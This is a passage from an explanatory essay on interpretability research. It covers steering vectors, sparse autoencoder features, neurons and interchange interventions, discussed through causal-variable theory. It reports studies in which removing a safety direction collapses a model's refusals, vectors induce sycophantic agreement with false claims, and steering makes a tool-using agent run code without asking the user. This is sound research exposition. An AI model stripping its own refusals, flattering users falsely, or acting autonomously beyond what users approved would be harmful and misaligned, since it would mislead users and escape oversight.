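On MMLU, a set of general-knowledge questions, all four vectors raised the share of answers in which Gemma-3 12B mentioned the cue by 24 to 28 percentage points. The first method raised it from 62% to 89%. For vectors built on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the first two methods gave similar directions, with a cosine of 0.80, but the optimized vectors were nearly at right angles to them. This is good evidence that different vectors can produce the same behavior, but Nguyen and colleagues compared the directions on GPQA,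 where steering had a much smaller effect than on MMLU.

Training can also produce several vectors for one task. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), a model learns a vector that gives a codename such as "City 12345" the meaning of a real city such as London. Training with different random seeds gave vectors with low cosine similarity to one another. They were also very different from the obvious candidate, the average activations for "London" minus those for the codename.

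Refusal vectors can be interchangeable for one outcome but not for another. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, dispute earlier work that traced refusal to a single direction. They built eleven refusal vectors from different kinds of request, including hate speech, questions with missing information, and tasks beyond the model's abilities. Each vector was the average difference in activations between requests of one kind and harmless ones. Cosine similarities between the vectors were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

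Adding any of the eleven vectors had a similar effect on how often the models refused 200 test prompts. As the strength increased, the models refused more of both the harmful and the harmless requests. But the style of refusal depended on the vector. One vector led the model to cite a policy, while others led it to ask for missing details or deflect the question. In terms of the two-coordinate example, the refusal rate depends on the first coordinate and the style on the second.

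The similarity in refusal rates is partly a ceiling effect. Joad and colleagues chose strengths at which the models refused at least 90% of harmful requests, and rates near 100% leave little room for the vectors to differ. They also tested weaker settings, where some of the vectors for requests unrelated to safety took effect more gradually.

The effect also depends on whether an analyst adds a vector or removes the part of the activations that lies along it. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but the models still refused roughly 30–50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. Removing a direction built from a mixture of all eleven kinds of request suppressed refusal much more broadly. "Turn refusal up" therefore has a fairly definite effect on the refusal rate, but the effect of "turn refusal off" depends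 on which refusal direction the analyst removes.

### One name for several behaviors

The closest parallel to total cholesterol is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) separates two of its components. If a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5, the model may agree, even though it gives the right answer when nobody suggests a wrong one. It may also praise the user, whether or not the claim is correct. The paper compares both behaviors with genuine agreement, in which the user's claim is true.

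Separate vectors for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise were built from arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple facts. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two agreement vectors were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25, their similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The praise vector had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both of the others at every layer.

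Steering confirmed that the different directions affect different behaviors. Adding the sycophantic agreement vector made the model accept more false claims but had little effect on praise or on its agreement with true claims. Adding the praise vector increased praise but had little effect on agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues found the same pattern in two smaller models.

"Reduce sycophancy" therefore leaves open what should change, just as "lower total cholesterol" does. An analyst could halve a combined sycophancy score by removing flattery, and the model would still agree with as many false claims as before. In both cases, the remedy is to replace the total with its components. The evidence for separate control of these behaviors is limited, because the unsteered model almost never agreed with false claims in the main experiment, which used only questions the model could answer correctly.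 The researchers mostly showed that they could induce the behaviors separately, not that they could remove them separately from a model that already has both.

Sycophancy may have more than two components. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) argues that two models with the same sycophancy score may agree with users for different reasons, one to win approval and the other to avoid conflict, and that the same fix may not work for both.

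Vectors with different names can also have the same main effect. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested vectors for five traits in a tool-using model. All five mainly made the model more autonomous and less deferential. The "persistence" vector had an effect of d = 0.52 on persistence but 1.29 on autonomy. For "risk calibration", the figures were 0.40 and 1.29.

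The two vectors still led the model to take different actions. Without steering, 78% of its actions were questions to the user. Under the autonomy vector, 48% were running code and 44% were web searches, while under the tool-use vector 88% were web searches. The vectors look similar if you measure only how often the model acted without asking, but the difference matters to whoever is responsible for the computer it was running on.

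### One vector on different prompts

Even a single vector can have different effects on different prompts. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues for the finding that a probe may be accurate even when steering along the same direction does not reliably change behavior.

Averaging hides some of this variation. Suppose one pair of prompts gives an activation difference of (1, 3) and another gives (1, −3). Their average is (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with each difference. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) therefore measures how closely the individual differences agree with their average. Pairing the same prompts differently can change this measure without changing the steering vector.

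*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) describes a vector whose side effects depend on the wording of the prompt. The model agreed sycophantically in 93% of cases when the prompt was casual, but only 5% when it was neutral and 2% when it was addressed to an expert. A vector built from activations on casual prompts was meant to reduce sycophancy, but it turned out to represent agreement in general. On difficult facts, it reduced the model's agreement with *correct* statements by 3% under casual prompts and by 30% under neutral ones, where there was almost no sycophancy to remove.

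This is consistent with the clean separation that Vennemeyer and colleagues found. They used labeled examples to distinguish false agreement from true agreement, and the two directions diverged only in later layers. A vector from an early layer, or from prompts that don't make the distinction, could easily combine them.

The effect of steering also depends on the subject matter of the prompts. In Gemma-3 12B, the first of the four methods that Nguyen and colleagues tested increased mentions of the professor's opinion by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on a set of reasoning problems and 6 on GPQA. In the smaller Gemma-3 4B, it had almost no effect on any of them. A vector built from one set of questions worked about as well on a second set as a vector built from that second set, so the variation came mainly from the questions and the model.

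How well steering vectors control style depends on the trait. According to *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), vectors for formal tone and bullet points worked well in both models tested, while those for rhyme and screenplay format were among the least effective in both. The vectors for emoji use and onomatopoeia each worked in only one model. Some vectors produced little of the intended trait or made the text incoherent.

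*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) tests whether a vector has a consistent meaning by applying it to many instructions. For each instruction, a language model compares the steered and unsteered replies and describes the main concept that steering introduced. If the descriptions are similar across instructions, the vector has a consistent meaning. The same procedure could compare vectors that different researchers have called "formality", but it depends on the language model detecting the differences that matter.

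### What a steering study should state

To keep one result from being mistaken for another, Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers specify an estimand and an equivalence class as well as the intervention class (the edits they allow). The *estimand* is the exact quantity they want to know, and the *equivalence class* is the set of hypotheses their evidence can't tell apart. An estimand is identifiable if every hypothesis compatible with the evidence gives the same value for it.

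Their refusal example shows why the estimand has to come first. The same word can refer to three different questions.

| Question | What a positive result supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Do the activations predict refusal? | An analyst can read refusal from this layer | Whether the layer helps to cause refusal |
| Does editing the activations change the refusal rate? | The edit works on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the edit works on new attacks |
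| Which edit would have made the model refuse one particular harmful request that it obeyed? | That edit would have worked in that case | Whether it works on any other prompt |

Under the proposal, the estimand for the eleven refusal vectors could be the change in the refusal rate on harmful and harmless prompts. For Gemma-2 9B, the intervention class would be adding one of the eleven vectors at layer 20 with a strength of 100. All eleven give similar refusal rates, so the choice of vector makes little difference to the estimand. But the evidence then can't show which vector is "the direction that controls refusal", so it doesn't support a claim to have found *the* refusal direction.

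A different measurement can make the equivalence class smaller. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. The filings look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, examining the style of the replies or removing the directions reveals differences between the refusal vectors.

"When Interventions on Learned Concepts Are Well Defined" accepts that steering shows a vector can be used to control a model. To establish that the vector is also a variable the model uses, the paper calls for evidence that it works on other kinds of prompts, affects only the intended concept, and combines properly with other edits. The paper suggests that identifying a group of related directions may be enough for steering, while editing individual facts requires identifying each variable separately.

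### The pragmatic objection

Many people who use steering vectors don't care whether they have found a variable inside the model. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should choose measurable tasks where success would help with a larger goal, and judge methods by their results on those tasks. On this view, a vector that makes a model refuse dangerous requests without harming its other answers doesn't need a unique meaning. Similarly, a doctor can prescribe a drug that prevents heart attacks without knowing which kind of cholesterol is responsible.

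Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if its cause also holds outside the test. Several internal explanations may fit the test equally well but lead to different predictions about new prompts. They cite steering vectors that have the wrong strength on unfamiliar inputs and probes that fail when the data change. They argue that by identifying the variable, researchers learn which assumption to check and what kind of failure to expect if it is false.

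Nguyen and colleagues tested their faithfulness vectors on other cues and datasets and found that they carried over, without first showing that any one direction was unique. But they had no good way to predict where steering would work. Across the four cues they tried on GPQA, the accuracy of a probe for cue mentions was unrelated to the size of the steering effect.

The pragmatic view is convincing when several vectors have the same effect on everything the user cares about, because the choice between them then makes no practical difference. It is weaker when the tests cover only some of the prompts or outcomes that matter. Someone who tested the anti-sycophancy vector only on casual prompts would have seen correct agreement fall by 3% and might reasonably have used it, unaware that the loss on neutral prompts was ten times as large. Testing neutral prompts too would solve this, as a pragmatist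 can answer, but someone has to think of doing it. The suspicion that "sycophancy" might include ordinary agreement is a good reason to run that test.

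## Sparse autoencoder features: different dictionaries give different variables

A sparse autoencoder, unlike a steering vector, provides both a value for each feature and a direction that changes it, so "raise this feature by 2" is a definite edit. But a second autoencoder trained on the same activations usually learns a different set of features. Choosing between such sets is an old problem in the theory of causation, and it arises even in systems with only two variables.

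### One system, two sets of variables

Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, considers two particles with positions P₁ and P₂ on a line. Neither affects the other. We can describe the same particles with two other variables:

C = 2P₁ + P₂
D = P₁ + 2P₂

The positions P₁ and P₂ can be recovered from C and D, because P₁ = (2C − D)/3 and P₂ = (2D − C)/3. For example, if C = 7 and D = 8, the positions are 2 and 3. HDL and LDL, however, cannot be recovered from total cholesterol, which gives only their sum.

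| Action | P₁ | P₂ | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Set P₁ to 0, leave P₂ alone | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Set C to 4, leave D alone | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Moving one particle changes both C and D, and changing C alone moves both particles. So whether an action changes only one variable depends on which other variables the description includes.

This creates ambiguity if we know only one of the variables. Take two switches, A and B, and let C record whether they are in different positions. If we describe the switches using A and C, changing C alone means flipping B, but if we use B and C, it means flipping A. Someone who has only C can't tell whether "change C" means flipping A or flipping B, and Spirtes sees no natural way to choose.

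*Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) extends the result about translation to linear structural equation models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. The title refers to "grue", a color invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman that roughly means green before a certain date and blue afterwards. Eberhardt then asks whether we can decide which variables to use by considering whether interventions are possible, or by preferring simpler systems.

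The positions seem to be the better variables for intervention because each particle is in its own place, whereas changing C alone requires moving both particles by coordinated amounts. If they are far apart, no mechanism could do this reliably and instantaneously without a faster-than-light signal. But Spirtes doubts that this matters for most of science. IQ and personality don't occupy separate regions of space, and neither do GDP and inflation. A drug could also change total cholesterol without changing the difference between HDL and LDL. In a neural network, ease of intervention is even less useful for choosing variables, because an analyst can write any values into the activations, which makes setting C alone as easy as setting P₁ alone.

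Simplicity helps more. If P₁ and P₂ are independent and equally variable, C and D have a correlation of 0.8, even though neither causes the other and they have no common cause, so a causal graph of C and D needs an extra link. The difference is larger if one of the original variables affects the other. For example, if B = 3A + noise, rewriting the system in terms of 2A + B and A + 2B makes each variable depend on the other, and the single arrow from A to B becomes a feedback loop.

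However, different sets of variables can give equally simple graphs. If the positions are normally distributed with equal variance, their sum and difference are also independent, so a graph of the sum and difference is exactly as simple as a graph of the positions. Spirtes notes that in linear systems with normal distributions, infinitely many sets of variables avoid unexplained correlations.

Sparse autoencoders use a different kind of simplicity, sparse activity, to break such ties. If each true feature is zero most of the time, a mixture of several features will be active more often than any one of them, so a penalty on activity should favor the unmixed features. This fails in large dictionaries because the penalty also favors mixtures for another reason.

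### Woodward's criteria

Woodward assumes that some variables are better than others for causal analysis, and proposes several criteria for choosing them:

- An intervention on the variable should be unambiguous and have a definite effect on the outcome.
- It should be possible to set the variables in a model independently of one another.
- People should be able to measure and manipulate them in practice, other things being equal.
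- The causal relations between them should hold in a wide range of circumstances.
- The causal graph should be sparse, with few arrows.

Total cholesterol fails the first criterion when HDL and LDL have opposing effects. C and D satisfy the second criterion just as well as the positions do, so it gives no reason to prefer one set of variables over the other. The feedback loop fails the last criterion.

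Woodward doesn't think such criteria make causation a matter of taste. Someone whose goal is causal explanation rather than prediction is committed to certain standards, and the system itself determines which variables meet them. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2016) argues that the interventionist account in Woodward's earlier work places too few effective constraints on variables, so it either gives no reason to prefer high-level explanations to low-level ones or leads to explanations that are too abstract. The criteria are partly a response to this sort of worry, but they have no set weights, and a variable may meet one well and another badly.

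### How training settings determine the features

Before training a sparse autoencoder, the analyst chooses how many features it will have and how strongly to penalize their activation. A random seed sets the initial weights. All three affect which features the autoencoder learns.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical network that represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can have one for each color and one for each shape, so representing a blue square takes two active features. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination of color and shape, so a blue square takes only one active feature.

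The sparsity penalty favors the second, larger dictionary. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length one, and the network represents a blue square as their sum. Two separate features reconstruct it with values of 1 and 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single feature that points along the sum reconstructs it equally well with a value of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favors the combined feature if the dictionary is large enough to include it. The larger dictionary then has no feature for "blue", and an analyst who wants to add blue must choose between the features for a blue square, a blue circle and a blue triangle.

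Real dictionaries show a related effect called feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work in which a feature for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary text characters, split into three in a larger dictionary, with one active on letters, one on digits and one on encoded text. The same work found features for general mathematical text in small dictionaries and for particular kinds of mathematics in larger ones.

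A general feature can also remain in the dictionary but fail to activate on some inputs it describes, which researchers call feature absorption. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes an example based on work by Chanin and colleagues. A dictionary has one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". When "lion" appears, the "lion" feature is active and may keep the "starts with L" feature at zero. If an analyst turned off "starts with L" on this word, the output would not change, because the feature was already off. The analyst could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the first letter.

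### Raising "mathematics" through algebra or geometry

Suppose activations have two coordinates, and a small dictionary has a mathematics feature with direction (1, 0), whose value is the first coordinate. In a larger dictionary, this feature splits into algebra, with direction (0.8, 0.6), and geometry, with direction (0.8, −0.6). Suppose also that the model's score for the next word "equation" is the sum of the two coordinates, and its score for "triangle" is the first minus the second.

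There are several ways to raise mathematics by 2:

| Edit | Change in activations | "Equation" | "Triangle" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2 × mathematics | (2, 0) | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Add 2.5 × algebra | (2, 1.5) | +3.5 | +0.5 | +2 |
| Add 2.5 × geometry | (2, −1.5) | +0.5 | +3.5 | +2 |
| Add 1.25 × each | (2, 0) | +2 | +2 | +2 |

The effect on the average score is determinate because it is 2 in every row, but the effect on "equation" ranges from 0.5 to 3.5. An analyst who measures only whether the text becomes more mathematical would therefore miss the differences in word choice between the four edits.

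As with the two switches, holding the other features constant doesn't remove the ambiguity. In the larger dictionary, raising mathematics means adding algebra if geometry is held constant, and adding geometry if algebra is held constant.

The small dictionary offers only one way to raise mathematics, but the problem remains because that edit is equivalent to an equal mix of algebra and geometry, which the analyst did not choose. If the training text had contained far more algebra, the learned direction would probably lean toward algebra, and the same instruction would have raised "equation" more than "triangle".

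### Are the features canonical?

Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature divides into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity on eight autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 features, trained on activations from the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They also examined two autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests completeness by moving features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error. A drop in error means the feature added information that the smaller dictionary lacked, while a rise means the smaller dictionary already had this information and now represents it twice. Features whose directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smaller GPT-2 dictionary tended to reduce the error.

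Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure". The smallest dictionary's error was 0.59 higher on text where this feature was active than on other text. For the dictionary that contained the feature, the difference was 0.29. So the larger dictionary captured information that the smallest one missed, and didn't only divide existing features more finely. An analyst using the smallest dictionary would have had no feature for changing "make sure".

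To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. The second autoencoder had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each of 49,152 directions. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into pieces that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of such pieces, GPT-4o-mini, a language model, picked the right original feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

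These pieces explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of "Einstein" may not be a combination of simpler features. But the pieces resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of similar size, which suggests that large dictionaries often combine features that smaller ones represent separately. If so, raising "Einstein" in the large dictionary also raises "Germany" in the small one, and analysts using the two dictionaries would disagree about whether the edit changed one variable or several.

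Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. They studied only two fairly small models and measured reconstruction and descriptions, not how editing a feature changes the output. Whether two dictionaries imply different values for a particular effect is a separate question, as the constructed example shows.

### Different seeds, different features

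Autoencoders can learn different features even when they are trained with the same settings. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, changing only the random seed. Both had 32,768 features and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the researchers first had to match features between dictionaries. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder's vectors and once on the decoder's, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of features were shared. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a dictionary still appeared in none of the others. In Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two dictionaries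 with 131,000 features shared 30%.

Many of the unshared features had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted fairly accurately where it would be active. The feature matched to it in the dictionary from the second seed was active on short strings of characters inside longer words, and the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.10. An analyst who used only the second dictionary might never have discovered the first feature.

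The overlap fell as Paulo and Belrose added features or allowed more of them to be active at once, and it rose with longer training. Autoencoders with a fixed number of active features were less stable than those with the penalty on total activity. Earlier studies of small dictionaries trained with that penalty had found that over 90% of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose don't think absorption is the main cause of the instability, since longer training increases both absorption and the overlap.

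More recent evidence suggests that the unshared features may matter less than we would expect from their number. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained autoencoder, across several models, layers, dictionary sizes and designs. Stable features carried most of the information relevant to reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features individually had weak effects, and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or wording.

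The unstable features also tended to lie in lower-dimensional subspaces that did reappear. For example, two dictionaries might cover the same plane, one with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the other with (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Each description can be translated into the other, as with the positions and their sum and difference. "Set the activations in this plane to (2, 0)" is the same edit in both dictionaries, but "raise the first feature by 2" is not. Where seeds disagree this way, an analyst could intervene on the subspace and state the values of all its coordinates.

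This is reassuring for interventions on stable features, but less so for rare ones, because a feature with a weak average effect could still have a strong effect on the few inputs where it is active. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled distinct features from different seeds to build more stable autoencoders that explained no less of the variance. This stability makes results easier to repeat, but a feature that appears in several dictionaries can still mix two things the network processes differently.

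Joshi and colleagues hold that the usual evidence for a sparse autoencoder describes one set of coordinates but doesn't show that the set is unique. Good verbal descriptions of the features aren't enough either, since automated scores for such descriptions can be high even for random structure. Researchers need additional assumptions or data to establish uniqueness. One method, the sparse shift autoencoder, uses pairs of samples between which some concepts change. Under its assumptions, it recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, it can't separate them.

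### The case for neurons

The choice of dictionary would matter less if networks had preferred variables. Neurons, here the hidden units of a language model's feedforward (MLP) layers, are the obvious candidates because they don't depend on a seed or dictionary size that a researcher chose. But Anthropic (2023) rejected neurons as the natural unit of analysis because many respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example was a neuron in a vision model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

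Several papers in 2026 challenged this view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) went further and argued that researchers can study neurons directly, without first training a second network to untangle them.

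Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. Another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The exact figures depend on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as a single function. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

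On this account, much of what looked like arbitrary mixing is a neuron coming to respond to cases related to those it already detected. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also retrained the vision model from the early research with ordinary improvements to its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% of those in the improved model's last layer were.

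A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), adds experiments on one language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of neurons, another model was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that activate a neuron from random text.

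These numbers may not carry over to other models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number an analyst must account for per token rose about twentyfold.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at both what activates a neuron and what it contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks like an arbitrary mixture when judged by its inputs, but it has a single, simple effect on the output, which the automated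 description of its inputs doesn't mention.

By this measure, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Their outputs also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Shone and Dunlap tested this second result by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, not just by reading their activations, so it matters for interventions.

### What a preferred basis would settle

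If neurons are the right variables, then the variables for a given network don't depend on seeds or dictionary sizes. Two analysts who set the same neuron to the same value at the same token perform the same experiment. They may still give the neuron different names, but they can check which name fits.

The structure of a network also gives a reason to prefer neurons to mixtures of neurons. In the simplest kind of feedforward layer, each neuron applies a function such as max(0, u) to its own input u. If two neurons receive inputs of 2 and −1, their outputs are 2 and 0, which sum to 2. If they receive 1 and 0, their outputs are 1 and 0, which sum to 1. The inputs sum to 1 in both cases, so the sum of the inputs doesn't determine the sum of the outputs. A causal graph of the layer therefore needs more arrows when its variables are sums and differences than when they are neurons, and Woodward's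 preference for sparse graphs favors neurons. This argument doesn't apply in the same way to the residual stream, where many steering vectors and autoencoders operate. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output, and no such function acts on its coordinates one by one.

Having a preferred set of low-level variables, such as neurons, isn't enough to define the high-level ones. Most concepts that people want to change involve more than one neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. "Remove this fact" therefore doesn't specify which neurons to change or by how much, and different choices could have different side effects. Similarly, "lower total cholesterol" doesn't specify how much to change HDL and LDL.

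The neuron basis also doesn't fix a level of detail across networks. Cammarata trained versions of the vision model over a 300-fold range of sizes. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. "Raise the car neuron" is therefore a definite edit in the small network but ambiguous in the larger one. This is feature splitting again, except that the size of the network determines how finely the concept divides, rather than the size of the analyst's dictionary. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that whether a neuron represents one concept or several can depend on what counts as a single concept.

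Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do. This makes neurons useful for control, but it doesn't settle these questions, and it adds one more way to carry out an instruction such as "make the model more formal".

Finally, a definite direction may not have the same meaning at every strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that steers a model toward four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer toward their own task but, when added together, steer toward an unrelated one. Because these vectors were trained to behave this way, they show that such behavior is possible but not that it is typical of neurons. They do rule out the general assumption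 that knowing which concept a direction represents tells us what increasing its strength will do. The *Titanic* neuron raises the same doubt on a smaller scale, since its low values normally occur in text about other ships.

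## Logic and arithmetic tasks: how the chosen variables change the account of a model's reasoning

Two algorithms can give identical answers to every question but reach them by different steps. On small logic and arithmetic tasks, researchers can write out the candidate algorithms in full and see how their choice of variables changes the account of a model's reasoning.

### Two formulas with the same answers

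Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained GPT-2 Small to answer "true" or "false" about a sequence of six tokens, t₀ to t₅. The answer depends on three comparisons:

- o₁ is true if t₂ and t₄ differ;
- o₂ is true if t₀ and t₅ differ;
- o₃ is true if t₁ and t₃ are the same.

The correct answer is (o₁ and o₂) or o₃. The model was trained only on inputs and answers, and it reached 99.7% accuracy. It may have learned the and-first formula, which works out "o₁ and o₂" and then combines the result with o₃ using "or". But it could also have learned the logically equivalent or-first formula, (o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃).

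| o₁ | o₂ | o₃ | o₁ and o₂ | o₁ or o₃ | o₂ or o₃ | Answer (both formulas) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | F | F | F | F | F | F |
| T | F | F | F | T | F | F |
| F | T | F | F | F | T | F |
| T | T | F | T | T | T | T |
| F | F | T | F | T | T | T |
| T | F | T | F | T | T | T |
| F | T | T | F | T | T | T |
| T | T | T | T | T | T | T |

The formulas agree on all eight rows of the truth table, so ordinary inputs can't distinguish them, but swapping an intermediate result can. For example, suppose only o₂ is true in the base, so its answer is "false", and only o₃ is true in the source, so its answer is "true".

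- If the model uses the and-first formula, we copy the source's value of "o₁ and o₂", which is false. The base's o₃ is also false, so the answer stays "false".
- If the model uses the or-first formula, we copy the source's value of "o₁ or o₃", which is true. The base's "o₂ or o₃" is also true, so the answer becomes "true".

Swapping o₃ itself would not distinguish the formulas, as long as the swap changes o₃ everywhere the formula uses it. The result would be another row of the table, where the formulas agree.

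### Diagnosing a score of 0.78

Li and colleagues propose a four-step procedure for finding out why an alignment works only some of the time:

1. Keep only inputs that the model answers correctly, so that a failed swap doesn't merely reflect a model that is bad at the task.
2. Choose a variable and search for the part of the activations that best matches it, for example with distributed alignment search.
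3. Swap that part between all pairs of inputs in a sample. Link two inputs if the swaps in both directions give the predicted answers, then look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs have links.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, and see which properties of the input it relies on.

The first hypothesis deliberately had only one variable, the final answer. The search found a nearly perfect match at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce the answer. It also found a partial match earlier, at token position 77 in layer 7, with an interchange intervention accuracy of about 0.78. We might take the partial match to mean that the model has mostly worked out the answer by that point.

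Sorting the inputs into two groups suggested that the site did not hold the answer. Swaps usually worked within a group but often failed between groups. "o₁ and o₂" was always false in one group and always true in the other. When "o₁ and o₂" is false, the answer is o₃, so a site that holds only o₃ looks as if it holds the answer.

This explanation predicts roughly the right score. If the site holds only o₃, a swap fails when the source's o₃ is false and the two inputs differ on "o₁ and o₂". Each comparison is true about half the time, so "o₁ and o₂" is true for a quarter of inputs, and the probability of failure is

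0.5 × (2 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.19

The expected accuracy is therefore about 0.81, close to the 0.78 that Li and colleagues found.

The same calculation shows how much the accuracy depends on the test inputs. If "o₁ and o₂" is true for a fraction r of them, the expected accuracy is 1 − r(1 − r), which rises to 0.91 when r is 0.1. If the test set contained no inputs with both o₁ and o₂ true, the accuracy would be 1, and an analyst would conclude that the site holds the final answer.

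Only the group where "o₁ and o₂" is false provides evidence about the site. In that group, the answer varies with o₃, so successful swaps show that the site carries o₃. In the other group, the answer is always "true", so even an edit that did nothing would pass every test.

### Recovering the intermediate steps

Li and colleagues next added "o₁ and o₂" to the hypothesis as a separate variable, o₄. They found a nearly perfect match for o₄ at position 81 in layer 7, and a partial one at position 78 in layer 5. They sorted the inputs again, using the partial match, and found a group in which o₁ was always false. Whenever o₁ is false, o₄ is false too, so a site that holds o₁ can partly match o₄. They then searched directly for the individual comparisons and found o₁ at position 78 in layer 5 and o₃ at the site where they had started.

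| Variable the analyst looks for | Result | Natural conclusion about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 0.78 at position 77, layer 7 | It has mostly worked out the answer there |
| Final answer, with inputs sorted | Swaps fail between inputs that differ on "o₁ and o₂" | It has only checked o₃ there |
| o₄, meaning "o₁ and o₂" | Nearly perfect at position 81, layer 7 | It works out "o₁ and o₂" as a separate step |
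| o₄ at an earlier site, with inputs sorted | One group always has o₁ false | It checks o₁ before combining it with o₂ |

Every row describes the same network. The classifiers, using either the truth values of the comparisons or sparse autoencoder features, could also predict which group new inputs belonged to, so the groups were not due to chance in the sample.

Li and colleagues conclude that the model uses the and-first formula. The nearly perfect match for o₄ is good evidence for this, because the or-first formula has no such step. However, they report searches only for o₁, o₂, o₃ and o₄, not for "o₁ or o₃" or "o₂ or o₃". If searches for those had also succeeded, the experiments would have supported both formulas. Li and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to supply the task and hypothesis that the method starts from, and that they mostly tested single-variable hypotheses.

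### Positions in a list and languages of cities

The same procedure can show that an account of a model's reasoning holds for only some questions. Li and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled a cup?" To test whether the model finds the position of the relevant statement and then looks up the name there, they replaced the whole layer 15 activation vector at the last token of the question.

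Only 24% of input pairs passed in both directions. Nearly all the successes involved the first three statements or the last one, and the hypothesis mostly failed for the six in between. Earlier researchers had found this pattern by checking each position by hand. A classifier using sparse autoencoder features could pick out inputs on which 98% of swaps worked. So "the model looks up the position" is a good account for statements near the ends of the list, but a test with only those statements would have made it seem true in general.

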